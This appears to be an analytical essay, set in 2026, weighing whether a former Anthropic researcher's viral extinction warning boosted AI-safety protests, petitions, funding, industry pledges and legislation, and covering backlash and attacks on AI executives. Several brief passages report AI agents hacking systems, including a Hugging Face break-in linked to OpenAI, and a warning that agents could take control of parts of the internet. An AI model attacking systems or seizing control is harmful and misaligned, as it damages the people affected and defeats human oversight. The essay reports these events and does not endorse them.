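Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a much older charity best known for defending green belt land, grew faster over a different concern, data centres. Its supporter list grew from 400 to 4,000 as companies planned at least 21 of them in Scotland, though nothing connects that rise to Coxon.

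Even in PauseAI's new audience, some people had concerns other than extinction. Joseph Miller, who runs the British branch, said that handing out leaflets at Brixton tube station had never been easier. But the people who stopped to talk were worried about pupils' minds and sloppy office work, and those who mentioned AI killing everyone were mostly younger.

### Marches

| March | Reported attendance |
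|---|---|
| London, summer 2025 | A few dozen |
| London, February 2026 | 300 at its peak; 500 over the day, by an organiser's count |
| San Francisco, March 2026 | Nearly 200, by the organiser's count |
| San Francisco, 11 July 2026 | About 400, or "over 200" |
| London, late November 2026 | "Hundreds" |

The marches were growing before Coxon became known. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* called the February march the biggest AI protest Britain had seen, though it was tiny compared with protests for other causes. In San Francisco, Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reported a crowd of about 400 in July, twice the organiser's figure for March. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* put the July crowd at just over 200, which would mean hardly any growth. Either way, the July march took place five days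 before Hugging Face announced its break-in, so neither the attack nor the post can explain its size.

The November march is the only one in the table from after the post. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* puts attendance at "hundreds", which could mean anything from 200 to 900. If attendance was near the bottom of that range, the march was no bigger than February's. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the week of the post, but no attendance figures for them seem to be available.

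### Petitions, pledges and money

On 3 October a group of video creators launched Team Human, a petition for a global slowdown through international agreements. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the campaign, says the creators have more than 300 million subscribers combined, though this counts people who follow several of them more than once. The link to the post is plausible at most, because a campaign with that many partners may have been in preparation since the summer. Neither organisation seems to have published a signature count.

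The form on Team Human's *#TeamHuman* asks for a name and also for an email address and postcode, which a campaign doesn't get from a like on X. The organisers can therefore send each signature to the signer's representative, and presumably ask the signer to do something more demanding later.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is trying to organise a march on Washington through an assurance contract, in which people promise to act only if enough others promise too. The march will go ahead if 100,000 people sign. This addresses the fear that few others will turn up, and it suits a belief that people are reluctant to admit.

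New funding was also available, but there is little sign that it reached grassroots groups. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* listed the opportunities in mid-September. The largest was a call from Coefficient Giving for founders of technical safety projects, with up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. On 25 November, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) still described grassroots groups as very underfunded compared with the rest of the field. Gates used to run such a group and compiled the post with other groups that wanted donations, so the assessment isn't neutral. But if many small donations had arrived in September, a fundraising appeal in November would probably have mentioned them.

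### Why support often stops at a click

In *The Structure of Online Activism* (2014), Kevin Lewis, Kurt Gray and Jens Meierhenrich studied how often people who support a campaign online go on to do more for it. They used complete donation and recruitment records from the Save Darfur "Cause" on Facebook, where people could join a campaign against mass killing in western Sudan, invite their friends and give money. More than a million people joined, but 99.76 per cent of them never donated through the page and 72 per cent never recruited anybody. The page raised roughly $100,000 in under three years.

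If the same 0.24 per cent of the 790,000 people who liked Coxon's first post had given money, there would have been about 1,900 donors. At the Darfur page's average gift of about $29, they would have given about $55,000 in total. Joining a campaign is a stronger commitment than liking a post, so the true figure could well be lower. Members of the Darfur page may also have sent cheques or written to Congress, which the study did not record.

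Liking a post might even replace more useful help. Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza tested this in 2014 and found that it depends on whether other people can see the first act. In one experiment, they gave students a Remembrance Day poppy, either to wear or sealed in an envelope, and then asked for a donation. Students given the envelope donated more than those wearing the poppy, who gave about as little as students who had received nothing. The explanation is that people who show support publicly already look good to others, while those who show it privately are led to think about what they value. Visibility made no difference among people who already felt that the cause matched their values.

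On X, only the author can see who liked a post, but everyone can see who reposted it. If the finding applies to reposts, some of Coxon's 164,000 reposters had already got what they wanted from the cause. It is very uncertain whether it does, because the experiments involved small tokens and small favours.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci is more concerned with what happens to movements that grow quickly, and in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) she compares the 1963 March on Washington with protests organised online. The organisers of 1963 had to arrange buses, a sound system and food for about a quarter of a million people. The tedious work taught them to make decisions together, and a politician who saw the crowd could infer that its organisers were capable of much more. The protesters who filled Istanbul's Gezi Park in 2013 gathered within days, but they had no agreed way of choosing representatives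 or changing tactics, so they struggled when the government offered to talk.

PauseAI's leaders had made a similar argument before September. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* describes their daily work as building a constituency that makes good policy politically possible and durable. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive, wrote that collecting signatures or newsletter subscribers is only the top layer, and that PauseAI was organising people who would bring in their own friends. (He was explaining why richer groups such as ControlAI had longer lists.)

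PauseAI wasn't ready for the influx of people. Within a week of the thread, Fournes published an appeal titled "Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything", telling supporters to spend the next few days contacting journalists and politicians, and admitted that the organisation was "capacity constrained". PauseAI Global and its American counterpart had also recently split (acrimoniously, according to Astral Codex Ten), so Americans who wanted to join that week had to choose between them.

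### Campaigns that did raise money or members

Online attention sometimes leads to donations. In the summer of 2014, people filmed themselves tipping iced water over their heads to raise money for research into the nerve disease ALS. The ALS Association received $100.9 million between 29 July and 29 August, compared with $2.8 million in the same period a year earlier. Each participant named friends who had 24 hours to do the same or donate, so those friends knew what to do, by when, and who would notice if they didn't.

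The American Civil Liberties Union received more than $24 million in online donations over one weekend in January 2017, after President Trump banned travel from several mostly Muslim countries. Its lawyers were already in court, so donors could see what they were paying for. Moms Demand Action, which campaigns for gun control, began as a Facebook page the day after the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012. It grew into a lasting organisation with chapters in every state.

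Coxon had no charity to fund and no lawsuit under way, but he did gain followers. By the time Kleine Zeitung published *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder*, he had nearly 300,000, or about one for every 570 views. In *Six things I learned about social media rage*, boz, who normally writes about Latin American politics, describes posting a grumpy comment on a World Cup match that X's feed showed to more than 100,000 people. It brought in roughly zero followers and no newsletter subscribers. At Coxon's rate, it would have brought in about 175 followers. Some of Coxon's followers must have come from television, but the comparison suggests that many of his viewers wanted to hear more from him and weren't just annoyed to find him in their feed.

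### Amodei's essay

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, four days after the thread. He warned that AI agents might be able to take control of parts of the internet within six months to a year. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Sam Altman agreed and said that pace had been a "primary topic" at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who had called Coxon's thread a set-up that week, posted "Dario is right".

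Business Today presents these events as a domino effect that began with Coxon. The order of events is right, but nobody seems to have reported when Amodei began writing. He could have written the whole essay in those four days, or finished one he had already started.

Much of the content was older. In their July letter, AI company employees had already asked for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, as thezvi records in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so Amodei's company had already backed the phrase he used as his title. The evaluators weren't a new idea either. METR's report of 5 November followed 11 weeks of work inside Anthropic, so its researchers must have arrived around 20 August, or earlier if there was a gap before publication.

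So the timing rules out the post as the origin of these ideas, but the post may have affected when Amodei published them and how urgently he wrote. He faced pressure from his own staff. Business Today, citing the New York Times, reports that an Anthropic employee wrote in an internal chat, "Jacob took the group chat public," and another replied that this was a good thing.

Some employees went further after the essay. Pamela Mishkin organised a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to hold the chief executives to their commitments, and Cassie Pritchard began trying to organise a safety-focused trade union. These efforts come closest to answering Coxon's question about whether researchers should keep their heads down. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where his team was designing faster AI chips, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. The statement thezvi quotes doesn't mention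 Coxon, so a link is plausible but unconfirmed.

### Congress and the White House

Much of the legislation that people discussed in September was older than the post. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had presented a nearly 300-page draft of the Great American AI Act in June (Leicht, *The Flood*). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would turn state rules on safety plans and incident reports into federal law (thezvi, *AI #179 Part 2*). Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence came five days before the post. California's governor signed AI bills the day after the post, but the legislature had already passed them.

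| Action | When | Link to the post |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft | June | Ruled out by timing |
| FRONTIER Act | July | Ruled out by timing |
| Sanders's bill | 3 September | Ruled out by timing |
| California's AI bills | Signed 9 September | Passage ruled out by timing |
| Sanders's letter to senators | September | Documented |
| Pro-Human Assembly | 15 September | Plausible for attendance, doubtful for the event itself |
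| Senate hearing on rogue AI | About the end of September | Plausible |
| White House accord | 29 September | Plausible |

The best documented response is a letter, reported by RedState, in which Sanders cited Coxon and called senators to a private briefing on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. Sanders was already convinced of these dangers, but he could now cite Coxon's account of them.

A week after the thread, Sanders and Steve Bannon headlined the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Arranging a forum with both men probably took longer than that. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which uses the same slogan, had appeared in March with backers ranging from the AFL-CIO's technology institute to the Congress of Christian Leaders, so the unusual alliance also predated the thread. The thread may have increased attendance. Common Dreams reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen called that week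 for the country to "pump the brakes" until it had mandatory safeguards and testing. He mentioned the fears of the people building the technology, which sounds like a reference to Coxon but could equally be one to Amodei.

Lawmakers became easier to reach. Nate Soares told the magazine Intelligencer that he had gone to Washington to see one representative and about six came through the room, asking how much time was left and what they should do. But Greg Casar was worried about extinction before Coxon said anything, because he had read Soares and Yudkowsky's book.

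The Senate hearing was about AI agents attacking computer systems. Josh Hawley displayed a slide about Hugging Face, and the witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo and the president of METR. A pseudonymous observer called Tenobrus, whose account thezvi reprints, thought the senators were well informed and all wanted new law soon. One senator asked whether Congress should make it illegal for AI to improve itself. Tenobrus already wanted the senators to take the danger seriously and admitted to being "incredibly encouraged", so the account may be too favourable, but the hearing is at least evidence that interest had lasted three weeks.

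The investigations by the Federal Trade Commission and California's attorney general concerned the hacking incidents rather than the warning. Axios reported that the commission's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

President Trump, by contrast, called the warnings a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But on 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. No court can enforce it. The post may have contributed by frightening voters five weeks before an election, but the companies' leaders had themselves been asking for outside evaluators. Public Citizen's *Tech Executives At AI Roundtable Donated Over $200 Million* (2026) points to another influence, the money that executives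 at that week's meeting had given to Trump's super PAC and favourite projects.

Congress had little time to do more because the House began a seven-week recess the week after the thread. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* predicted that no AI law would pass before the new year, and that seems to have held into December. No one appears to have shown that the warning changed an election result on 3 November. Even after its sudden rise, AI ranked only 22nd among voters' issues in September. In December, 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* said that large majorities wanted more caution but that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them".

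### Distrust of the warning's backers

In a July essay, Anton Leicht anticipated part of the backlash. He thought AI safety money could improve American policy, but warned that it would provoke opponents and raise suspicion if it flowed too narrowly and visibly. Two months later, Coxon's critics were reading grant records. RedState argued that before Congress legislates on predictions of extinction, it should know who helped bring them to its attention. Senators who dislike regulation can now deflect questions about AI by asking about a public relations firm.

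Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that the report about the firm doesn't challenge what Coxon said about the danger. But people who distrust a speaker easily come to doubt the claim too, particularly when few people can check it.

Keeping both parties in one movement had already been difficult. In April, Humans First, a group that had called itself nonpartisan, appointed the Republican activist Amy Kremer as chair and said it would now concentrate on conservatives. Its progressive staff left to form their own organisation. The split suggests that campaigners found it easier to talk to each side separately. The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, took it as proof that the group had been astroturf all along, but it is weaker evidence for that. Separate campaigns may recruit more people, but they risk leading each side to see the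 issue as its own party's.

The industry was also divided. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed a broad slowdown. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. His company had been the victim of the summer's worst incident, but that evidently didn't lead everyone there to Coxon's conclusion.

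### Threats and attacks

The known attacks on AI executives came before the post. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an activist's alleged threat. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, reports described him as a senior member of the group Stop AI, which condemned violence.

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that he had written online about existential risk from AI and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack. If the allegations are true, his motive probably included a fear of extinction that he had held since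 well before Coxon gave a date.

Within 48 hours police arrested two more people over shots at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection with the first man, and their motive isn't publicly known. The same month, somebody fired into the home of an Indianapolis politician in protest at plans for a data centre.

Many people outside the AI world were delighted by the petrol bomb. Instagram users, some under their full names, asked where they could contribute to a bail fund. Campaigners who want a broader movement would be recruiting from a public that includes people who feel this way, though joking on Instagram is one of the least demanding ways to show support.

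In September, vandals smashed windows at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and at a nearby software company, and left graffiti reading "burn the data centers". The slogan suggests anger about data center construction rather than extinction, and nobody seems to have linked the vandalism to Coxon. Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at Leiden University, thinks more people could turn to violence if demands for accountability and democratic control of AI go unmet.

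Fournes rejects even peaceful disruption like Pull the Plug's. He called it "extremely counterproductive", because it lets the companies describe their critics as criminals. In August, a month before Coxon resigned, Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters, apparently becoming the first anti-AI protester jailed for direct action.
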